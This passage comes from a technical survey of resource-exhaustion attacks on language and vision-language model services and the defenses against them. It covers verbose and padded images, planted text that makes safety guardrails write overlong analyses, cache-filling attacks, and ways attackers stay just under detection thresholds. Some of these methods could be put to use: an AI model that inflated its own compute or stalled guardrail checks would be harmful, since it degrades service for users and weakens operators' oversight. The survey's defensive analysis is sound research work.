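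Deciding which prompts count as ordinary is also hard. In *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind verbose images, ran a similar test of RECITE, their attack that alters images to make a model repeat itself. Their ordinary prompts had an average perplexity of 202 on a Llama model, about 14 times the figure in the table, so a threshold of 100 would reject a prompt with that average perplexity. This study and the one in the table share several authors and report identical values for the gibberish prompts, so the gap probably comes from the choice of ordinary prompts. The text accompanying RECITE's images had a perplexity of only 43, because the attack is in the pixels.

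A long prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish from a perplexity filter. If 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000 follow 980 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 15, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 17. Checking the prompt in short windows solves this, but it also produces more false alarms when people paste serial numbers, chemical formulas or log files. People who write in a language that the scoring model handles poorly also trigger false alarms.

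A hard question in natural wording has ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter does not reject it. Tests on ReasoningBomb showed that other input checks also have trouble detecting naturally worded attacks.

### Rewriting prompts and asking a model to check them

A server can also have a model paraphrase the prompt before answering it. Gibberish computed for an attack depends on its exact tokens, so rewording may make it ineffective. A variant that takes less compute makes small random changes to the prompt instead. In a self-check, the model judges whether the prompt looks like an attack before answering it.

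Zhang and colleagues scored these defenses on the same three models. The scores appear to give the share of prompts that each defense handled correctly:

| Prompts | Random changes | Paraphrasing | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG-DoS | 80–100% | 0–100% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 0–50% | 0–80% | 100% |
| P-DoS | 0–20% | 0% | 0% |

Paraphrasing scored 100% against gibberish on two models but 0% on Mistral, which the paper doesn't explain. It never worked against P-DoS, perhaps because a reworded request can still trigger behaviour the attacker trained into the model. Every score is a multiple of 10%, so the samples may have been small.

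The self-check did best, but only against attacks with suspicious text. When Gao, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge the prompts used with RECITE, it failed to detect the attack. A self-check would also find little that looks suspicious in a difficult mathematics question.

Paraphrasing can't remove a request for length without changing what the user asked for. A faithful paraphrase of "write 10,000 numbered lines" is still a request for 10,000 lines. Paraphrasing can also damage legitimate requests that depend on exact wording, such as correcting a sentence, finding a bug in a program or interpreting a clause in a contract. The operator could leave quoted text and code unchanged, but an attacker could then put the gibberish there.

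Paraphrasing also generates output. At the earlier example prices, a request with a 5,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer costs about $0.003. Having a model with the same prices paraphrase the prompt adds $0.01, which makes the request more than four times as expensive. The operator would probably paraphrase only short prompts or those that another check has flagged.

### Cleaning retrieved documents

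When an attacker plants text in a web page or file, the user's question is harmless, so the server has to examine the fetched material. It can remove text that a person viewing the page wouldn't see, discard passages unrelated to the question, or replace the document with a summary. For example, if someone asks for a museum's opening hours, the server can drop a long logic puzzle hidden in the page, which also shortens the prompt.

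Relevance is harder to judge when the planted text fits the topic. A strict filter may also remove a footnote or exception that the correct answer depends on. Summarising has the same weakness, and the summariser still has to read the attacker's text.

Rewriting planted text doesn't necessarily make it safe. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted planted text for a system in which several models pass information to one another. The adapted text still caused severe delays after being rewritten along the way.

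### Predicting the length of an answer

A small model can estimate the length of an answer from the prompt before the main model begins. If the estimate is high, the server can require the user to confirm the request, reserve memory for it or place it in a separate queue. Length is easy to predict for a transcription or a request that states a length, but hard to predict for a proof.

Answers to the same prompt vary in length between runs, so even a good predictor can only give a range. An estimate can still serve as a rough value for L*, the length of a complete, competent answer. Suppose the text of a request is "Describe this picture" and the predictor estimates 50 tokens. Because the predictor reads only the text, an altered image can't change this estimate. If the server caps the answer at four times the estimate, the answer can't exceed 200 tokens, even if the general cap is 8,000.

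The same rule would cut off a user who asks "What does this page say?" about a dense document. A predictor that also reads the image could avoid this mistake, but an attacker could then raise the estimate by altering the image. An attacker who writes the prompt could also raise it through the wording, so the server still needs a fixed maximum.

### Why image changes can be fragile

Input purification transforms an image before the model processes it, to destroy small adversarial changes while keeping what a person would notice. Verbose images rely on very small colour changes, so even mild processing may disrupt them.

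JPEG compression erases some of the changes an attack makes to an image and magnifies others. It describes each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 20, a strength of 43 becomes 40. If an attack raises it to 48, it still becomes 40, so the change disappears. But if the attack raises a strength from 49 to 54, the rounded value jumps from 40 to 60.

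Shrinking a picture to half its width and height replaces each group of four pixels with roughly their average. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 to those pixels cancel out, but four changes of +8 leave the average 8 higher. Resizing therefore works best against patterns that vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

Adding random noise to an image may interfere with adversarial changes, but less than one might expect, because the effects of random changes tend to cancel out while those of adversarial changes add up. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values. If a model just summed the effects of changing each value, coordinated changes would have a total effect nearly 400 times as large as typical random changes of the same size. Real models are more complex, but the calculation suggests why faint noise may not be enough.

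Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model trained to reconstruct realistic pictures from noisy ones. The noise hides the adversarial pattern, and the reconstruction restores the visible content without the pattern. The added noise can be stronger than the main model could handle. However, purification requires another neural network, often with many passes per picture, so it could take more compute than generating a short caption.

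### What the image studies tested

There is little direct evidence on these defenses. *VLMInferSlow* (2025) describes an attack that prepares images without access to a model's weights. Across four captioning models, the attack lengthened captions by an average of 82% on 1,000 MS-COCO images and 77% on 1,000 ImageNet images. The researchers tested one defense, quantization, which reduces the number of distinct values in an image.

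They tested quantization on Flamingo with MS-COCO images. The attack made captions 128.5% longer without quantization and 124.4% longer with it, so the defense removed only about 3% of the added length. The increase in energy use fell from 115.2% to 110.3%. The researchers conclude that quantization doesn't work against their attack. They don't state how coarse the quantization was or whether they applied it while preparing the attack images. Their version of Flamingo also had a very small language model, with 125 million parameters.

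Quantization might fail because it can preserve the average change an attack makes to an image. Suppose it rounds colour values to multiples of 32 and an attack raises each value by 8. If the original values are evenly spread, about a quarter of them cross a rounding boundary and move by 32. The average change is still 8, but it is concentrated in fewer values.

The researchers also applied noise and JPEG compression to ordinary pictures. They used these as comparisons for the attack, not as defenses against it. The table gives the change in caption length on MS-COCO:

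| Model | Ordinary image with noise | Ordinary image with JPEG | VLMInferSlow image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | −4% | −8% | +128% |
| BLIP | +19% | +29% | +72% |
| GIT | −18% | +21% | +76% |
| Florence | +2% | 0% | +52% |

JPEG compression alone made BLIP's captions 29% longer, so purification can itself increase output. However, the compression was heavy and changed the images about eleven times as much as the attack did, by a standard measure of distance between images.

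Gao and colleagues didn't test purification on verbose images, but they did vary the size of the adversarial changes. On BLIP-2, reducing the limit from 8 colour steps to 4 cut the average output on MS-COCO from 227 tokens to 141, and a limit of 2 cut it to 92. A purifier that reduced the changes to a quarter of their size might therefore still leave output about ten times as long as an ordinary caption. The output could be shorter than that, because the researchers prepared new images for each limit, while a purifier would weaken an image after the attacker had finished it.

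Tests on other models give mixed evidence of how fragile these images are. In the VLMInferSlow tests, verbose images prepared on one model and tried on another changed average caption length on MS-COCO by between −7% and +8%. But Gao and colleagues found that images prepared on BLIP increased MiniGPT-4's output from 45 to 229 tokens. Both tests changed the model rather than the image, so neither shows whether JPEG compression, resizing or diffusion purification would work.

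Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether RECITE could be detected from the accompanying text or by people looking at the images. The 40 participants identified only 6.9% of the altered images as harmful. The researchers' proposed defense penalises repeated sequences during generation and doesn't process the image. It cut average output by more than half, but they warn that strong penalties can damage ordinary answers.

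### Attackers who account for purification

An attacker who knows how a service processes images can treat the purifier and the model as one system and prepare an image that still inflates the output after processing. For example, if the service shrinks images, the attacker can favour changes that remain after neighbouring pixels are averaged. He can also look for an image that works under most versions of the noise if the purifier adds random noise. Purification makes such an attack harder to prepare, and may make the changes more visible, but doesn't rule it out.

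Keeping the purifier secret offers limited protection. The search method in *VLMInferSlow* relies on the service's answers and token probabilities, which both reflect any purification. The search would therefore adapt to the purifier even if the attacker did not know how it worked. At the paper's settings, preparing one image takes about 5,000 queries, and the researchers acknowledge that request quotas would restrict the attack. An operator can also withhold token probabilities and look for accounts that submit thousands of nearly identical images.

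Gao and colleagues used about 67,000 joules to prepare one verbose image for BLIP-2, as much energy as generating roughly 209 of the inflated answers. They note that an attacker would need to reuse each image many times. A server could exploit this reuse by storing fingerprints of images whose answers reached the output cap and setting a lower cap when those images reappear. The fingerprints would have to match cropped and recompressed copies, or the attacker could easily evade detection.

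### What purification costs ordinary users

People who need long answers about images often submit the pictures that purification damages most. Transcribing a contract, for example, depends on reading small print, which is rarely needed to describe a holiday photograph. If a server shrinks a page with 50 lines of text to 224 pixels high, the size BLIP-2 uses, each line gets fewer than five pixels of height, too few for the model to distinguish the letters.

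JPEG compression tends to discard fine patterns first, including thin lines in charts, decimal points and faint marks in medical scans. Diffusion purification can cause less obvious errors. If the added noise makes a digit illegible, the diffusion model may draw a different digit that looks as sharp as the original.

An operator can limit these losses by purifying images only for tasks such as short captions. The server can also answer from the original image and use a purified copy to estimate the answer's length. If the copy leads to a 50-token caption and the original has already produced 1,000 tokens, the server has reason to stop. This preserves fine detail, but it requires extra computation and would flag a legitimate transcription if purification made the text illegible. An attacker could also try to inflate both answers.

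### When the filter is a language model

Some filters are language models, so attackers can inflate their output too. Zhou and colleagues studied guardrails that check each action an agent proposes, such as running code or clicking a button. These guardrails read the agent's recent context, write a safety analysis, and allow or block the action. The researchers planted text in that context that made the guardrails write far longer analyses than their decisions required.

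The 13- to 63-fold increase in guardrail tokens mentioned earlier came from tests on eight models. Six older denial-of-service methods achieved at most a 1.2-fold increase, because guardrails usually inspected their text without acting on it. In complete agent systems, latency increased up to 18-fold for a desktop agent, 36-fold for a coding agent, 131-fold for a web agent and 148-fold for the system with several cooperating models. An agent can't continue until the guardrail finishes, and one planted document can delay other agents that share the guardrail.

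Adding another filter in front of the guardrail didn't solve the problem, because the planted text was fluent and resembled ordinary safety analysis. A token cap limits how much text the guardrail generates, but the operator then has to decide what happens when the guardrail reaches the cap without a verdict. Allowing the action creates a way around the safety check, while blocking it lets the attacker stop the agent from working. Zhou and colleagues also found that more capable guardrail models could produce longer analyses, because they followed the planted structure more closely.

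A classifier that returns a single score avoids this form of inflation because it doesn't write an analysis. The computation it needs still depends on the length of the input, which the server can cap separately. However, Zhou and colleagues argue that classifiers are worse at recognising actions that are dangerous only in context. An operator could use a classifier for routine actions and reserve a token-capped guardrail for risky ones. If the guardrail reached its cap, the system could pause the action and ask a person to decide, though this would cause delays and wouldn't suit an agent that runs unattended.

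## Per-user quotas and fair scheduling

Unlike an output cap, a quota limits how much one account can use over a period, however many requests it sends. When the server is full, fair scheduling determines whose request runs next. Neither method requires recognising an attack, but both require the operator to identify which requests come from the same person.

### Token buckets

Operators often enforce a quota with a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits, not pieces of text, so it is clearer to call them credits. Each account has a bucket that holds at most D credits and refills at r credits per second. When a request arrives, the server updates the balance, b:

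b ← min(D, b + r·Δt)

Δt is the number of seconds since the last update. The server then subtracts the credits the request requires, or delays or refuses the request if the balance is too low. In any period of W seconds, an account can use at most D + rW credits.

Suppose each output token uses one credit, the bucket holds D = 20,000 credits, and it refills at r = 10 credits per second. An account that starts with a full bucket can generate 20,000 tokens in a burst, the limit set by D, and up to 56,000 in its first hour. Over the long run, r limits its use.

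A language model server doesn't know how many credits a request will use until the answer ends. If it subtracts credits only then, an account with one credit left could start 50 requests at once and generate 400,000 tokens if each is capped at 8,000 tokens. The server could instead reserve 8,000 credits for each request, but a full bucket would then admit only two requests at a time, even if each needed 300 tokens. Returning unused credits as soon as an answer ends reduces this problem. The server can also subtract credits during generation and pause the request at zero, although a paused request still occupies memory unless the server discards its key-value cache.

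### What to count

The operator also has to choose what a credit covers. The table compares three workloads, using the example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Memory use over time is measured in token-seconds, so 100 tokens held in the cache for 10 seconds count as 1,000. A request with a prompt of P tokens and an answer of L tokens, generated at v tokens per second, uses about (PL + L²/2)/v token-seconds. The table assumes v = 25.

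| Workload | Requests | Tokens | Price | Token-seconds of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten short answers (100 tokens in, 300 out each) | 10 | 4,000 | $0.0050 | 30,000 |
| One long answer (100 in, 3,000 out) | 1 | 3,100 | $0.0046 | 192,000 |
| One long prompt (5,000 in, 300 out) | 1 | 5,300 | $0.0030 | 61,800 |

A request limit counts the long answer as a tenth of the load of the short ones combined. Token and price limits count them as nearly equal, but the long answer uses more than six times as much memory over time. Memory over time is therefore the best unit for preventing a full cache, and tokens or money are best for limiting the bill.

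Charging for memory-time is hard to explain to customers, because the same answer costs more when the server is slow. An operator could instead charge for tokens and separately limit how much cache each account can use at once.

A token quota, like an output cap, has to count reasoning tokens. A quota on visible text alone would miss nearly all the work that the *ReasoningBomb* prompts cause.

### Fair queueing by tokens served

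A quota can refuse a customer while GPUs sit idle. Fair queueing avoids this by limiting an account's share only when others are waiting. The Virtual Token Counter, which Sheng, Cao and colleagues introduced in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024), applies the idea to generated text. The server keeps a counter for each account and admits the next request from the waiting account with the lowest count. The counter rises as the server works:

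c ← c + w_in × input tokens + w_out × output tokens

The weights reflect the different amounts of compute needed for reading and writing. When an account returns after a break, the server raises its counter to at least the lowest count among active accounts. Otherwise someone could stay away for a week and then monopolise the server.

If input tokens have a weight of 1 and output tokens a weight of 3, a request with 100 input and 300 output tokens adds 1,000 to the user's counter. An attack request with 100 input and 8,000 output tokens adds 24,100, so an ordinary user whose counter started at the same value could send about 24 requests before the scheduler serves the attacker again. If ten accounts always have requests waiting, each gets about a tenth of the service, however long its answers are.

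Fair queueing doesn't limit the provider's total cost, because an attacker can still use all the idle capacity. It also divides service among accounts rather than people, so an attacker who controls nine of ten busy accounts gets nine tenths of the service. A token-based counter doesn't stop a few long answers from filling the cache once they are running.

### PD3F's resource index

The Virtual Token Counter tracks how much an account has used. Zhang and colleagues propose PD3F, which also tracks whether the account's requests looked abnormal. After each request, PD3F records the running time T, peak memory M, peak GPU utilisation G, input length L_in and output length L_out, and calculates two numbers from them.

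The consumption index measures how heavy the request was:

I_c = ‖(T, G, L_out)‖ / ‖average (T, G, L_out) for ordinary requests‖

The bars denote a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose an ordinary request takes 7 seconds, uses 95% of the GPU and generates 200 tokens, while an attack takes 140 seconds, uses 100% and generates 4,096 tokens. Then I_c is 18.5. The formula doesn't rescale the units, so output length dominates, and the ratio of the two output lengths (20.5) is nearly the same.

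The tendency index, I_t, measures whether T, M, L_in and L_out have the usual proportions. It is the cosine similarity between the request's four values and their ordinary averages, after subtracting the mean from each set. This should help distinguish a user with a very long document from an attacker whose short prompt produces a huge answer.

For each index, PD3F uses past ordinary requests to set a normal range from Q₁ − λ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + λ(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the index across those requests. For example, if the quartiles of I_c were 0.8 and 1.2 and λ were 1.5, the upper limit would be 1.8, and any answer much more than twice the average length would exceed it.

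### Reputation and scheduling

Each user starts with a reputation score, S_ini, and has a separate queue. In each round, the server takes requests from the users with the highest scores, S, then updates the scores:

| Situation | Change to S |
|---|---|
| Both indexes normal | + γ / I_c |
| Only one index normal | − γ |
| Both indexes over their thresholds | − γ × I_c |
| User has waited a long time | + δγ, up to S_ini |

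The parameter γ sets the size of the score changes, and δ, which is at most 1, sets the speed of recovery. If a score rises above a fixed multiple of the initial score S_ini, it drops to S_ini − γ, so a customer with a long record of short requests can end up with a slightly lower score than a new customer.

The score also determines a soft limit on the length of the user's next answer:

L_u = L_min + (S / S_ini)(L_max − L_min)

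L_max is the service's maximum output, and L_min is twice the average ordinary output. The version published in *Findings of EMNLP 2025* also caps L_min at L_max, which the earlier preprint by Zhang and colleagues did not. For example, if L_min is 1,000 and L_max is 16,384, a new account gets 16,384 tokens and a user with half the initial score gets 8,692. These values are illustrative, since the experiments capped output at 4,096 tokens.

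If S_ini is 20 and γ is 1, the attack with an I_c of 18.5 reduces the score S to 1.5 and the next limit to about 2,150 tokens. A second such attack would make S negative, and the formula could then give a limit below zero. The published rules set no floor for S, so implementers would have to add one.

Of the measurements PD3F uses, only the prompt length is final before a request ends. PD3F can therefore identify an account's first attack only after the attack has consumed computing resources. The method works best against attackers who repeatedly use the same account.

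### Ending the answer softly

When an answer passes L_u, PD3F doesn't cut it off. It changes the score of the end-of-sequence token so that the model becomes more likely to stop. The new score is

l′ = d(η − 1/(n − L_u)) × (l + Δ)

Here l is the original score, n is the number of tokens so far, and d is the average gap between the highest token score and the end token's score. Δ equals γ times the number of times the most repeated token has appeared since L_u. η controls how strongly the method adjusts the score.

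The formula as printed can lower the end-token score when it is meant to raise it. With d = 20, η = 1/8, Δ = 3 and 40 tokens past the limit, the multiplier is 2. A score of 5 rises to 16, but a score of −10 falls to −14, which makes stopping less likely until more repetition raises Δ.

In the examples that Zhang and colleagues plot, setting L_u to 1,000 made Llama 8B end attack answers near 1,000 tokens instead of running to 4,096. Because the model produces its own end token, the text may finish more naturally than under a cap, but a code file that ends early is still incomplete.

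### Checking the PD3F results

Zhang and colleagues tested six models against AutoDoS, GCG-DoS and P-DoS. They report average precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 99% for each attack, and average recall between 98% and 100%.

Some of the figures conflict. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For AutoDoS on Qwen 7B, precision and recall of 1.00 should give an F1 score of 1.00, but the published table has 0.95. On Llama 70B, precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.90 should give 0.95, but the table has 0.91. A more detailed table in the appendix implies that PD3F missed no AutoDoS attacks on Llama 70B, which contradicts the recall of 0.90. These discrepancies make the exact figures hard to trust, but they don't overturn the finding that the attacks in the test were easy to separate from ordinary requests.

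The "FPR" reported for PD3F is the share of its flags that were wrong, not the false-positive rate, so it depends on how many attacks the test contained. It was 5.4% for AutoDoS attacks on Mistral 7B. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary requests, PD3F wrongly flagged about 5.7% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, if attacks made up 0.1% of traffic, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

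The main throughput experiments simulated ten ordinary users with five requests each. PD3F usually completed ordinary requests more than four times as fast as first-come, first-served scheduling and more than twice as fast as round robin, which gives users turns in a fixed order. The best improvement over first-come, first-served was nearly 500%. The table shows how much of this depends on the reputation scores:

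| Ordinary requests completed per minute | No attack | AutoDoS | GCG-DoS | P-DoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, full PD3F | 8.54 | 1.71 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| Llama 8B, round robin instead of reputation | – | 0.82 | 2.19 | 2.60 |
| Llama 70B, full PD3F | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B, round robin instead of reputation | – | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Zhang and colleagues label these rates as requests per second, but 50 requests in 351 seconds is 8.54 requests per minute. Reputation helped in every case. Soft stopping also helped. Without it, the total time for Llama 70B under AutoDoS rose from 18,758 to 67,943 seconds. Even with PD3F, ordinary users of Llama 8B got only 20% to 43% of their usual throughput under attack.

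The server in these tests ran one request at a time, so a long answer blocked every request behind it. This makes first-come, first-served scheduling look especially bad. Continuous batching already lets short requests finish before longer ones that arrived earlier, so the gain over first-come, first-served would probably be smaller on a modern server.

It is also unclear whether PD3F slows down ordinary requests when nobody is attacking. Llama 70B took 7,916 seconds to finish them with PD3F, compared with 4,750 under first-come, first-served. However, Zhang and colleagues describe performance without attacks as comparable, and four of the other five models were faster with PD3F. Changing the order of requests that run one at a time shouldn't change their total time, and Llama 70B finished a larger workload that included GCG-DoS attacks in 7,780 seconds. Differences in answer length or hardware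 may explain the slow run better than the scheduler does, but repeated trials would be needed to tell.

### Fill and Squeeze

Fill and Squeeze, the cache-filling attack that Wang and colleagues first published in February 2026, exploits a scheduling rule in vLLM's default configuration. When the request at the front of the queue doesn't fit in memory, the server makes every request behind it wait, even those small enough to fit. The attack fills the cache with long answers to cause this blocking, then adds just enough load to make the server evict running requests repeatedly.

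On Gemma3-12B, the plain-text version raised the mean time to first token for ordinary users from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds, which is the source of the headline factor of 742. The older ExtendAttack had already raised it to 10.55 seconds, so the new attack made the wait about nine times as long as the older one did.

Scheduling software can also make simpler attacks effective. SGLang, another serving program, reserves memory for text a request has not yet generated, so its memory budget fills sooner. Under Engorgio, the mean wait for Gemma3-12B was 201 seconds on SGLang, compared with 0.13 seconds on vLLM, where the attack had no effect.

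Wang and colleagues discuss several countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Expected benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit for each account | Slows one account | Attacker can use several accounts |
| Cache quota for each customer | Keeps one customer from filling memory | Needs to link accounts with the same owner |
| Letting small requests skip ahead | Keeps the queue moving | Attackers can send small requests too |
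| Fair queueing | Removes most of the blocking | May starve users with long inputs; running requests still slow others |
| Evicting the largest memory user first | Hits attack requests more often | Repeats more work for legitimate long requests |

They didn't test these scheduling changes, but they found that spreading the model over eight GPUs, which provided more cache, defeated an attack of fixed strength. The cache quota looks like the most direct remedy, but its value depends on preventing one attacker from using many accounts. If the cache holds 200,000 tokens and each customer may occupy 20,000, an attacker with ten accounts can fill it.

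Wang and colleagues also suggest tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens and isolating those who regularly generate the longest answers. However, a novelist who requests long passages with one-line instructions would have a higher ratio than an attacker who pads the prompt.

Their tests offer evidence for a simpler defense, a hard limit on length. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a context limit of 8,192 tokens, ordinary users waited 127 milliseconds during an attack and 144 without one. They nonetheless argue that such limits won't last, because the industry is moving towards contexts of a million tokens or more for work such as analysing whole code repositories.

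This argument holds for fixed limits that apply to everyone, since providers keep raising them, but it is weaker against limits in general. Reading a million-token repository doesn't require a million-token answer, so an operator can allow long prompts and still cap output. An operator can also allow very long answers but let each customer run only one at a time. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a context window of 128,000 tokens, so the lower limit in the test was presumably a server setting that an operator could apply to only some services.

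### A limit across all accounts

An attacker can defeat any per-account quota by spreading requests over more accounts. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in an image-recognition system. A small model on the user's device answers when it is confident and sends harder images to a shared cloud model. The attack altered images slightly to make the small model unsure, and this raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

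The Bounded Escalation defense gives every identity a token bucket with a depth of 5 requests and a refill rate of 0.69 per second. It also reserves half of the cloud queue's 64 places for authenticated clients and serves those clients first. All unauthenticated clients share an optional global bucket with a depth of 20 and a refill rate of 14.95 per second.

The first bucket lets each identity send at most 46.4 requests per minute on average. For 250 identities, the limits add up to 11,600 requests per minute, several times what the cloud model can process. The global bucket allows 917 requests per minute, no matter how many identities share it.

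In the simulation, 25 attackers split into 250 identities and sent a combined 25 cloud requests per second. Each identity sent only 0.1 per second, well below its limit, so the individual buckets refused almost no requests. Priority protected authenticated clients, with only 0.1% of their cloud requests taking longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for legitimate unauthenticated clients. Across all legitimate clients, the 99th-percentile cloud-request delay was 1.6 seconds.

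Adding the global bucket nearly eliminated late answers but harmed legitimate unauthenticated clients. The 13 such clients together sent about six cloud requests per second, and the attack raised total unauthenticated demand to about 31 per second. A bucket that admits 14.95 requests per second without distinguishing legitimate requests from attack requests would refuse about 52% of each.

A refused client in this system still gets the small model's answer, which is fast but less reliable. Gu and colleagues estimate that the global limit reduced accuracy across all legitimate requests from 89.7% to 85.5%. A chatbot may have no fallback answer, so a refusal could be worse for the user. A language service would also have to count tokens or memory in the bucket, because its requests vary far more in resource use than image classifications do.

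### A heavy legitimate user

Transcribing a 100-page document might require 50,000 output tokens. With the bucket from the earlier example (a depth of 20,000 and a refill rate of 10 per second), a server that reserves credits in advance would never start the job, because the bucket can't hold enough. A server that subtracts credits during generation would take 50 minutes instead of 33. Ten such documents a day would fit within the long-run limit of 864,000 tokens per day.

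This user needs a deeper bucket more than a faster refill. Raising the depth to 60,000 would let each document finish without a pause, but it would triple the burst available to every attacker's account. The operator could grant the larger depth only on request or after a period of paid use, or run such jobs overnight. Fair queueing suits the transcriber at quiet times, when the work can use idle capacity without affecting anyone else.

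Under PD3F, whether a user can get a second long answer depends on the tendency index, the less intuitive of its two indexes. Suppose a programmer asks for a 10,000-token file on a service whose answers average 500 tokens, which gives a consumption index of about 20. If the tendency index is normal, a score of 20 falls to 19 and the next answer can still be up to 15,615 tokens long. If the tendency index exceeds its threshold, the score falls to zero and the next answer is limited to 1,000 tokens, too few for another file of that size.

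The experiments don't show which would happen. Zhang and colleagues say in an appendix that legitimate long writing may score high on both indexes, but no such request occurred in their tests. Read literally, their scheduling rule applies the full attack penalty to any request that scores high on both. They checked answer quality on 100 examples from each of three benchmarks and found little consistent change, but those were mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions, which rarely need long answers.

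### When a planted image drains the victim's quota

A planted image can lock out a user whom the quota is supposed to protect, by using up that user's credits. In the *Hidden Tail* tests of invisible padding, answers averaged 80 tokens for ordinary images and 1,543 for altered ones. At those averages, a full bucket of 20,000 credits would cover 250 ordinary answers but only 12 inflated ones. The victim would see a dozen normal-looking descriptions, then a message about excessive use.

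The quota keeps the provider's loss small, and other customers may notice nothing, but the victim can't use the service. An attacker can therefore cut off a particular user by getting them to submit enough altered pictures to use up the quota, without overloading the server. A monthly spending cap makes the outage longer because it may not reset for weeks.

Developers are more exposed than individuals because all of their application's users may share one account's quota. If the application has a thousand users and 13 of them submit the image, the other 987 can lose access too. The developer can prevent this by giving each user a smaller quota within the account, so that the 13 exhaust only their own quotas.

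Reputation and priority rules can make matters worse. PD3F would detect a sudden rise in consumption and might lower the victim's score as if the victim were the attacker. Bounded Escalation would admit an authenticated victim's request through the protected queue, because authentication doesn't establish who prepared the picture.

A low output cap protects the victim most directly. If a captioning service stops each answer at 128 tokens, the same bucket covers at least 156 answers, even if every picture is malicious. The provider can also show how many tokens each answer used, including invisible ones, so that the user can find the picture that caused the long output. Refunding credits for answers that reached the cap would also help, but attackers who send their own requests would collect the same refunds, so the provider would have to limit refunds or review them by hand.

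## Whether attackers can stay just under the thresholds

Most defenses act when some quantity crosses a threshold, such as an answer's length, the share of repeated phrases or an account's tokens per day. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. For answer length, the argument that this always leaves room for an attack has four premises:

1. A threshold is usable only if nearly all legitimate requests stay under it.
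2. A few legitimate answers are many times longer than average.
3. An attacker can find out roughly where the threshold lies and produce answers just below it.
4. Below the threshold, longer answers still cost more.

If all four hold, an attacker can impose some amplification without ever crossing the line.

### How much amplification survives

Suppose the lengths of legitimate answers are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most answers are then fairly short and a few are very long. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithms, and let the operator put the threshold z standard deviations above the middle of the curve. The threshold is the median times exp(zσ), and the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). An attacker who stays just under the threshold can therefore exceed the mean by a factor of

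exp(zσ − σ²/2).

If the lengths of legitimate answers follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 400 tokens and σ = 1, the mean is about 660 tokens. A threshold that flags 1% of legitimate answers (z = 2.33) is then about 4,100 tokens, so an attacker can stay just under it with outputs about 6.2 times the mean length. Reducing the share of legitimate answers flagged to 0.1% (z = 3.09) raises the threshold to about 8,800 tokens, or 13.3 times the mean.

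The spread of lengths matters as much as the false-positive rate. The first two rows below are based on the averages and standard deviations of ordinary caption lengths in the verbose-image tests by Gao and colleagues, assuming that those lengths are log-normal too.

| Service | σ | Factor left, flagging 1% | Factor left, flagging 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | 0.36 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 descriptions | 0.87 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
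| Assistant in the example | 1.0 | 6.2 | 13.3 |
| Assistant with more varied users | 1.5 | 10.6 | 33.5 |

Real answer lengths won't follow the curve exactly, especially in the tail, but a cruder limit holds for any distribution. If 1% of answers are longer than the threshold, those answers alone add at least a hundredth of the threshold to the mean, so the threshold can't be more than 100 times the mean.

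### Testing the premises

How strict a threshold can be depends on what happens to the users who cross it. If they are banned or their answers are truncated, even a 1% false-positive rate is harmful, since the longest 1% of answers in the example contain about 9% of all legitimate tokens. If the server only gives long answers lower priority when it is busy, the operator might accept flagging 10% of legitimate answers, which leaves attackers able to inflate output by a factor of only 2.2.

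Generation lengths are heavy-tailed, at least for reasoning models, as Liu and colleagues report. Their results show how much these lengths differ between ordinary questions. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, while AIME consists of mathematics problems. The attack column gives results for the version of ReasoningBomb with prompts of up to 256 tokens.

| Model | Mean tokens, SimpleQA | Mean tokens, AIME 2024 | Mean tokens, ReasoningBomb |
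|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

On average, the models used ten times as many tokens on the mathematics problems as on the factual questions, but only 1.6 times as many under attack as on the mathematics problems. An operator who wants to allow such problems therefore has to accept most of the attack's amplification. GPT-5 is an exception, because it solved the same problems with less than twice as many tokens as it used on the factual questions.

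An attacker can easily find an output cap, because providers publish it and truncated answers show where it is. A hidden detector's threshold is harder to find, but an attacker who gradually lengthens answers learns roughly where it is after crossing it once. The operator could vary the threshold at random, but the attacker can stay under its lowest value, and legitimate users suffer whenever the threshold is low.

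Staying just below the threshold is harder than finding it, because the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times, and half the gap between the longest and shortest answers averaged about 16% of the mean length. If lengths are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 19% of the mean. An attacker who wanted 95% of answers to stay under the threshold would have to aim for a mean length of about 76% of it, which would reduce the factor of 6.2 to about 4.7.

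An answer at the 1% threshold uses more compute than the average legitimate answer, and the difference in memory use is even larger. It takes up about 14 times as many token-seconds in the key-value cache, if generation speed is constant and the prompt is short.

But extra cost isn't always harm. Gu and colleagues give a condition for when an amplified stage makes a system miss a deadline:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

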